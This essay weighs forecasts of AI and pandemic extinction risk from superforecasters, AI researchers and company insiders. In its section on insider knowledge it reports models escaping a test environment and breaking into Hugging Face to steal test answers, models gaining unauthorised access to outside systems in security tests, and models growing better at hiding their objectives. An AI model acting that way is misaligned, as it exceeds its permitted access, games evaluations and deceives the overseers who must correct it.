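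His puzzle about optimists also has a possible answer. Many forecasting questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, simple algorithms did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or trends that continued. Someone who habitually expects little change could do well in such a contest and then make the same assumption on a question where it is wrong. IARPA's choice of questions reduced this danger for the original superforecasters. But the correction that Clancy relies on is weak for rare events, since they seldom happen even when forecasters have underestimated their probability.

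### The thin record of experts

Clancy's remaining evidence is about track records, and he calls it scant. David Rhys Bernard asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters' ranges more often contained the true result. Clancy also cites a set of bioweapons forecasts in which the experts' lowest estimates came closest to what happened.

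Good ranges are a sign that people know the limits of their knowledge, and they should count in the superforecasters' favour. Their implications for estimates of extinction are less clear. Overconfidence makes a range too narrow and pushes a probability towards 0 or 1, so an overconfident expert who thought extinction unlikely would give it too low a probability.

Newer evidence does not support Clancy's position either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

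Clancy grants that experts may know of dangers that superforecasters haven't thought of, but replies that he used forecasts made after the two groups had exchanged arguments. That is true of most of the tournament, but the teams never debated extinction caused by pathogens, the subject his conclusion depends on.

### What a 3-in-4 chance implies

Even a reader who accepts Clancy's odds shouldn't simply adopt the superforecasters' estimate. Weighting the two annual risks by his credences gives:

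0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.02286% ≈ 0.0058%

The result is about 36 times the superforecasters' figure and a quarter of the experts'. When two estimates are this far apart, the higher one mostly determines the average unless the reader is almost certain it is wrong.

Clancy instead multiplies the 25% chance that the experts are right by a 50% chance that further discoveries in biology still matter to the danger and a 50% chance that faster science can't hurry the world through the dangerous period. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concedes that the losses in those cases might outweigh the gains in all the others. But he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience, so he recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both. His distrust is a reason to avoid weighing the losses against the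 gains, but it doesn't show that the gains would be larger.

### Do his reasons apply to AI?

Clancy left AI out of his report because large company laboratories drive its progress, mostly outside the academic system he was studying. His 3-in-4 figure is therefore not about AI forecasts, although readers could easily apply it to them.

Of his evidence, the part about predicting others carries over most directly to AI. Extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI, and the best predictors among the AI experts gave that a median of only 0.24%. Any pessimism that affects estimates of pandemic risk should also affect estimates of AI risk.

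Superforecasters' track record carries over badly to AI catastrophe, because they earned it on events such as coups and border clashes, which have past cases to count. Technicalities and colleagues suspect that specialist knowledge may help more in machine learning than in other fields. They give this only 40% confidence, and propose looking for competent machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters had proved themselves in ordinary times, and that someone who thinks AI is changing the world very fast may prefer to ask the people at the frontier.

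Defenders of the superforecasters can reply that extinction also depends on how governments and armies respond to a dangerous AI system, and superforecasters have spent years forecasting how governments and armies behave.

Applying Clancy's odds to AI would give a weighted chance of extinction by 2100 of about 1% (0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3%), nearly three times the superforecasters' own estimate. The adjustment is much smaller than it was for pathogens, because the two groups' estimates for AI differ only by a factor of eight.

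### Skilled forecasters with high estimates

Good forecasters don't all give low numbers. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety (2022), a small forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe prevents advanced AI from being built. (Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend.)

Eleven members answered, with estimates from 3% to 91.5%. The member who compiled them dropped the highest and lowest, converted the rest to odds, and took the geometric mean. For example, estimates of 50% and 10% are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which have a geometric mean of 1 to 3, or 25%.

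Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but that can hardly explain the whole difference from the superforecasters' 0.38%. Anyone who accepts both numbers must believe that an AI takeover leads to extinction no more than about 1.5% of the time.

Samotsvety's forecasters have a reasonable claim to skill. A few are superforecasters, and the group recruited most of the others for their strong records on public forecasting platforms. In the comments on *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, a reader observed that one member was about as accurate on the forecasting site Metaculus as the site's whole community combined.

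Its members had also prepared differently from most superforecasters. Most had read, or at least skimmed, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Careful study may have raised their estimates, or they may have come to share the report's concerns because they were friends reading it together.

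Social ties probably had some effect. Samotsvety acknowledges that it added some members through personal connections, which tilted the group towards the Effective Altruism community. The five members who had not been highly engaged in that community before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and several had become more involved since joining, but 14% is still high for people with no earlier commitment to the subject.

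In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a contributor cites Samotsvety as a reason to distrust the story that "the forecasters think x-risk is low". This is a good objection, even though the tournament had eight times as many superforecasters and paid them for accuracy. Someone who decides to trust good forecasters still has to choose among them. The Samotsvety member who compiled the figures trusted the group's own estimate more than a superforecaster average, but admitted to being biased about this. That member trusted individuals with good judgement who had spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk more than either.

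## The case for AI experts

The Samotsvety member who compiled the group's figures put most trust in people who had good judgement and had spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Supporters of the AI experts stress the time spent, arguing that forecasting skill can't make up for not knowing the subject, and that ignorance harms forecasts about AI more than forecasts about elections or border disputes.

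### Why knowledge may count for more here

Generalists have less to work with when they forecast human extinction from AI than when they forecast politics. To estimate whether a government will fall, they can look up how often similar governments have fallen, and they already have a passable understanding of politics from the news. Extinction from AI has no past cases, the systems that might cause it don't exist yet, and for years the news gave little idea of how the technology worked. People who build AI models at least know how quickly earlier models improved and which supposed obstacles turned out to be real.

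AI also changes fast, so a habit of expecting little change is more dangerous. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, shows how short-range scores can reward that habit, using the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In a year without the catastrophe, a forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who says 0% gets a perfect 0. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a decade of scores will probably favour the forecaster who wrongly says 0%.

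Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he is criticising fellow forecasters. He adds that they usually spend little time on each question, partly because the platforms pay badly or not at all. That matters more for a question that takes weeks of reading than for one about next month's inflation figure.

His best evidence is software engineer Dan Luu's review of long-range predictions. The people whose predictions held up relatively well knew their subject deeply and had learned from earlier mistakes. Those who did badly tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything, with a "cocktail party" understanding of each subject. Luu says his results differ from Tetlock's because Tetlock studied people who were mostly predicting outside their own fields. This is only a partial explanation, since Tetlock found that specialists did hardly better inside their fields than outside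 them.

Luu's finding is also mixed news for AI experts. His poor predictors included people who treated Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the future, and they did badly whether or not their favourite idea was correct. A sceptic could put some AI risk specialists in the same class. Sempere himself notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, failed to foresee the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

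### McCluskey's account of the tournament

Peter McCluskey took part in the 2022 tournament as a superforecaster but sided with those worried about AI. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, his 2023 account, he says that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

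McCluskey finds the sceptics' attitude easy to understand. Anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level machines always said to be about 30 years away. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. He thinks the AI industry had recently gone from overstating its progress to understating it, a change that is rare in any industry and that outsiders had no reason to expect.

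McCluskey's one clear success shows how a gap in knowledge can keep a forecaster's estimate low. A teammate thought it was a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other similar doubts he never got around to describing. An expert who commented on the account also recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations new to them and correcting their misreadings of the questions.

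McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. The closing survey gives this some support. When superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) or some equally transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median in that survey was 2% without that assumption. If the superforecasters were too doubtful about the technology, their low estimate for extinction was due in good part to a judgement that AI researchers are better placed to make.

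But McCluskey was hardly more impressed by the experts. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. The organisers seemed to have accepted anyone with a respectable publication on one of the tournament's risks. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed the best of them. Another participant, who came to the debate as a sceptic, similarly complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

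If few of the experts had worked on the systems themselves, the superforecasters never heard the case an AI researcher could have made. That weakens the claim that they heard the experts' case and rightly rejected it. The superforecasters may also have influenced the experts more than the reverse. During the debates, the experts' forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million. McCluskey kept to his forecast of $12 billion for 2030, while the sceptics forecast $100 million. By the time he wrote, he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single Anthropic model.

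McCluskey's judgement is open to question too. He raised his estimate of extinction from non-human causes from 0.01% to 2%, which was about 500 times the tournament's median. He did so mainly because he thought an alien police force might be watching Earth and might grow nervous about human plans to colonise other star systems. His account of what his teammates said is still useful. He gave more weight to leading AI researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became more worried after the tournament, than to anything that happened in it.

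### Knowing the systems and knowing the arguments

Knowing how AI systems work and knowing the reasons for thinking they could be dangerous both help in estimating the risk of catastrophe, but an expert can have one kind of knowledge without the other. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. AI risk specialists know those ideas well but may never have trained a model.

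Neither kind of expertise covers war, politics or disaster response, which also affect whether humanity goes extinct. Critics can therefore say that the experts are overreaching, because they are authorities on only the first steps towards catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on where the disagreement lies. The risk can be split into three steps:

P(extinction) = P(powerful enough AI is built) × P(it acts against humanity, if built) × P(humanity fails to stop it, if it does)

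Suppose a superforecaster gives the three steps probabilities of 30%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.3%. An AI expert gives 90% and 15% for the first two steps and takes the superforecaster's 20% for the last, which makes 2.7%. The expert's estimate is nine times as high, although the two agree completely about armies and governments. These numbers are invented, but they show that experts could defer to generalists on everything outside their field and still differ from them about as much as they did in the tournament.

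The objection would succeed if experts greatly underrated humanity's defences. Changing the last step from 20% to 2% lowers the expert's answer to 0.27% and eliminates the gap. The tournament's medians for 2100 don't suggest such an error, since the two groups differed much less over whether an AI catastrophe would end in extinction than over whether one would happen. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends partly on governments, so the comparison weakens the objection without refuting it.

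AI expertise is also relevant to whether an army could stop a hostile AI, because that depends on what the AI can do. Superforecasters earned their scores by predicting contests between people, whose abilities are roughly known. But AI expertise doesn't support every claim an expert makes. A researcher who says that an AI will invent tiny machines and overrun the planet in a month is making a claim about physics and manufacturing, and experience with language models doesn't make it more believable.

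### What AI researchers say

The fullest evidence on AI researchers comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

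| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. In 2022, the medians for the first and last questions were also 5% and 10%.

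The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A policymaker who quotes "the AI researchers' estimate" can therefore choose between 5% and 16% from the same 1,321 people. All the respondents also answered a more general question about how good or bad the result would be if machines one day outperformed humans at every task. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

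Wording can change an answer by much more than a factor of two. Grace and colleagues mention a related study of the general public in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, where people first saw examples of very unlikely events. That is a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody can assume that wording doesn't affect them.

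The 5% may also reflect little expertise. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. AI Impacts uses this to answer the charge that worried researchers inflated the result by replying more often. That is a fair answer, but someone who can't remember thinking about a subject and writes down 5% is probably choosing a round number to mean "unlikely but possible", not drawing on knowledge of neural networks.

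Most of the researchers surveyed (55%) said that people's concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstanding AI research. McCluskey, by contrast, thought that ignorance of the field made his teammates too calm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers', when asked an adapted version of the survey's first question before a talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so it doesn't represent the public, but its answers are a reason not to assume that people worry more as they learn more about AI.

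### How the researchers' timelines moved

The surveys' forecasts of AI progress are even more sensitive to wording than their forecasts of extinction. In 2023 the combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The questions also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the 69-year gap, but Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it.

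The estimates also depended on the form of the question. Respondents asked how likely the all-tasks milestone was within a given number of years put the 50% date 34 years away, while those asked how many years it would take to become 50% likely put it 17 years away. The published date combines the two. Analysts also have to turn each person's three answers into a full curve and then merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

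Changes between surveys are easier to interpret because the questions stayed nearly the same. The all-tasks date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Between the last two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the all-occupations date fell from 2164 to 2116. Defenders can say that the researchers responded to evidence, as good forecasters should. Critics can reply that people who understood the field well would have known how far it had come without seeing a commercial product. The researchers' early record isn't bad, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged the researchers about right overall.

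Estimates of extinction risk hardly changed while the timelines shortened. These results can be consistent, since the main question has no deadline and an earlier arrival doesn't by itself make AI more dangerous. But the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in the same year, so the researchers as a group did not treat faster progress as a reason for alarm.

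All these answers are now three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than Grace's earlier survey, though only 4% of those invited replied. It included open-ended questions, which can show what researchers bring up without prompting but don't produce a probability that a cost-benefit calculation could use.

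More recent reports suggest growing concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The questions were different, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. In September 2026, the AI risk specialist Paul Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), but "meaningful" is too vague to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

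### The 2026 Delphi study

The newest large set of expert estimates covers smaller disasters and a much nearer date. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, including people who study such risks professionally. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers.

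The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Of the five risks rated most severe, "dangerous capabilities" was given the highest chance, at 21.5%. This risk covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. The experts gave reckless competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance. Even with practical safeguards, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance, among them inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

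These figures are much higher than the tournament's, in which AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance. Most of the difference may come from how catastrophe was defined. The tournament required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. A financial crash set off by trading software could qualify without killing anyone. Superforecasters also give high probabilities when financial damage counts, as they did in the 2026 LEAP round.

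The published percentages are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, as they did in Grace's survey. They can't be added together, because the experts may have counted the same disaster several times. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, for example, could fall under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With overlap between the risks, the experts' answers are compatible with an overall chance not far above 21.5% or several times as high.

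Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, and use them mainly to rank the risks. The ranking is probably more dependable than the numbers themselves, because an expert who reads "catastrophic" too loosely will tend to do so for every risk on the list. The ranking may be enough for a government deciding which AI dangers to tackle first. But to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, a government needs an estimate of its probability, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts to give.

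## The case for industry insiders, and what their incentives do to it

Insiders have private information, and if it bears on the chance of catastrophe, their estimates rest on evidence that other people lack. But they also have a financial stake, and investors, recruits and legislators hear what they say, so anyone who uses their estimates has to consider their motives as well as their knowledge.

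### What insiders can see

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That week, OpenAI's staff knew more about the state of AI than anyone who judged it by the best public model.

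Insiders also see failures in models that outsiders can't test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so no outsider could have tested it. But insiders don't always know what their models are doing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

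Insiders may come to know less about their own models. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

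Spending and internal productivity are easier to measure. Anthropic's staff could know about its roughly $750 billion in computing commitments before the prospectus made them public. In June 2026 the company revealed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Quartz (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Staff who had watched those figures rise were well placed to forecast how fast AI would improve.

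But once such figures are published, superforecasters can use them too. Seeing them a few months early helps a great deal with forecasts about next year's models and much less with forecasts about 2100.

### The estimates and what they refer to

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They and hundreds of others agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

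Insiders have given their numbers separately, mostly in interviews and posts.

| Speaker | Position at the time | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "p(doom)", not defined | None |
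| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

Amodei gave his earlier figure to Fortune (2023). The 25% comes from a conference interview reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Those add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad, and nobody can tell how much of the 25% is extinction.

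Hubinger's figure is the only one in the table with both a definite outcome and a deadline, so it can be compared with the 2022 tournament's forecasts. The median forecast of extinction by 2050 was 1.1% among AI experts and 0.03% among superforecasters. Hubinger's estimate is at least nine times the experts' and more than 300 times the superforecasters', even though it covers a period that ends about 14 years sooner. He made it four years later, after a great deal of progress in AI. He is also one person, and a specialist in AI risk, so his estimate doesn't show what AI company staff in general believe.

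Other insiders have avoided numbers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called himself an optimist in 2025 but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote in September 2026 that he expected a permanent loss of control if anyone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that "most people could die". He did not estimate how likely anyone was to build superintelligence without better alignment.

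Some insiders are much less worried. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Insiders can also affect the outcome they are forecasting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. This is reasonable, but it makes a single figure hard to use. Suppose someone expects a 40% chance of disaster if companies race and 10% under strict rules, and thinks each course equally likely. Asked for one number, this person will say 25%. A minister who heard only that figure would undervalue the rules, which cut the risk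 by 30 percentage points, more than the entire 25%.

### Their record on AI progress

These estimates of catastrophe cannot be scored yet, but insiders' forecasts of AI progress can be, and they have been bolder than those of outside experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the LEAP team's first report, draws on surveys of 339 experts in 2025 and compares their forecasts with those of the heads of the leading companies. The leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel did not. The researchers also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panellists would then say each had come closest to the truth. On average, the experts expected only 23% to choose the rapid scenario, which most resembled the leaders' predictions.

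One of the panel's questions has already resolved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%. The report came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's model produced its proof ten months later. An expert who said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16 on that question, while one who said 30% gets 0.49. Hardly anyone who said 60% can have expected a proof within a year, though the result doesn't refute their forecast.

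That result suits the leaders' general picture of fast progress, though none of them had forecast this event in so many words. Their specific predictions have done less well:

- Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. It had not done so by then.
- Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later Anthropic, which surely used AI more heavily than most software companies, put the share of its own code at more than 80%.
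- Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. He has another year.
- Altman said in the same month that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's leaders were already invoking its arrival in September 2026. But the company also wrote the definition they use (outperforming humans at most economically valuable work), so outsiders will want a separate judge.

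In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The forecast sounds precise, but nobody can show it was wrong before May 2030, and even then he can say he only claimed it "could" happen. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which can be compared with the actual growth.

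So the leaders have been right about the direction of events, but the dates they gave were often too early. Inside knowledge probably explains part of their success, but someone who always says "soon" will also look good when AI improves fast. Musk's miss suggests that this habit explains some of it. Separating the two would require a record of insiders correctly predicting that something would *not* work, and company heads have little reason to publish such predictions.

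The gap may also have more to do with being a leader than with being an insider. The 76 industry members of the LEAP panel gave forecasts much like those of its economists, academic computer scientists and policy specialists. Only 20 of them worked for the five leading AI companies, too few to be conclusive. Still, if private information clearly pointed to much faster progress, the people with access to it should have made the industry group's forecasts at least slightly different from the other groups'.

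All this concerns how capable AI becomes and doesn't test whether a powerful AI would turn on people or whether people could stop it.

### Reasons to talk about danger, and reasons not to

Critics usually call company leaders' warnings a sales pitch, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. When Amodei published a long essay on AI's risks in January 2026, Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Many people also read Hubinger's post in September as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Others thought the post was a blunder.

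A reputation for caution also attracts staff. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He presents this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may be, but by his account safety also helps Anthropic compete for scarce talent.

Critics see a third motive in regulation, because large companies can afford tests and audits that would put small ones out of business. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is among those accused of spreading the view that Amodei wants to control the industry because he thinks only Anthropic can build AI safely. Amodei told Fortune (2025) that this was an "outrageous lie". Huang also has a financial interest, since a slowdown in AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

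Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, because plaintiffs can quote them and they give politicians a reason to act. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks because of what they could do. Warnings could also worry customers, such as a bank that wants to run Anthropic's software. The company told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

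Ordinary employees are mostly under pressure to stay silent. Many are paid partly in shares, which lose value if the public turns against the company, and most sign confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies held important information about risks that the public lacked, that confidentiality agreements kept staff from revealing it, and that whistleblower laws were little help because most cover only illegal acts. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. A month earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement.

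People who leave can speak more freely, but they tend to be the most alarmed. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over the dangers, though no one has counted the employees who looked at the same systems and weren't worried.

### How much to discount a statement

A small calculation shows what these incentives do to the evidence. Take an executive who may or may not privately believe that the risk is high, and suppose that a listener gives belief a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Executives who believe it say so in public 60% of the time. Those who don't believe it say so anyway 30% of the time, because it is good for business. Now the executive gives a warning:

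odds after = odds before × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

The warning doubles the odds that the executive is sincere, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. The warning is still more likely to be insincere, because there were four times as many non-believers as believers to start with, and believers are only twice as likely to give one.

Silence is also evidence, and here it would multiply the odds of belief by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, lowering the chance to 12.5%. It is much weaker evidence where confidentiality terms keep nearly everybody quiet. If only 10% of believers and 5% of non-believers would ever speak, an employee's silence lowers the odds of belief by only 5%.

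A sincere executive may still be wrong. Suppose the listener also gives a 20% chance that the risk is high, and thinks that insiders come to believe it is high 40% of the time when the risk is high and 15% of the time when it isn't. These figures imply the same 20% chance as before that an insider believes the risk is high. The table adds two other speakers, one who would lose by giving a warning and one who always says what they think.

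| Speaker | Believers who warn | Non-believers who warn | Chance the speaker believes it | Chance the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any statement | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Warning is good for business | 60% | 30% | 33% | 23% |
| Warning is costly | 30% | 3% | 71% | 33% |
| Perfectly candid | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

A warning against the speaker's own interests is stronger evidence, even though fewer believers give it, because hardly anyone who doesn't believe it would. Courts use similar reasoning when they admit second-hand reports of what a person said against their own interest. In the last row, even complete honesty brings the listener only to 40%, because insiders' judgement is assumed to be fallible. The weight to give Amodei's warnings therefore depends both on whether he means what he says and on whether people in his position are good at estimating this kind of risk.

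The percentages are invented, and in practice people disagree about which row a statement belongs in. Anthropic's prospectus warned the people it was asking for money that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That seems partly a statement against interest, but lawyers would probably have wanted such a warning whatever Anthropic's leaders believed. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus, and listing one too many does the company little harm. Mills reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's.

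According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If danger impressed investors, one would expect the company to emphasize it. This counts against the idea that its warnings are aimed at shareholders, although they might still be aimed at recruits or regulators.

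Hubinger's post is harder to explain as advertising than most. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Boasting about a product's power might help sell it, but admitting that you can't control it would be a strange way to advertise. His post belongs closer to the row for statements against the speaker's interest than to the row for ordinary statements.

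### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Events in the second half of 2026 were a harder test of the advertising theory. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of slowing AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further. It argued that companies must actually slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

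A promise to improve a product more slowly is unlikely to help sell it, though a warning about how powerful it is may. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders had made an illegal agreement that would leave customers with less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had acknowledged possible antitrust problems in the essay itself. His statement is more credible because he knew it might bring legal trouble.

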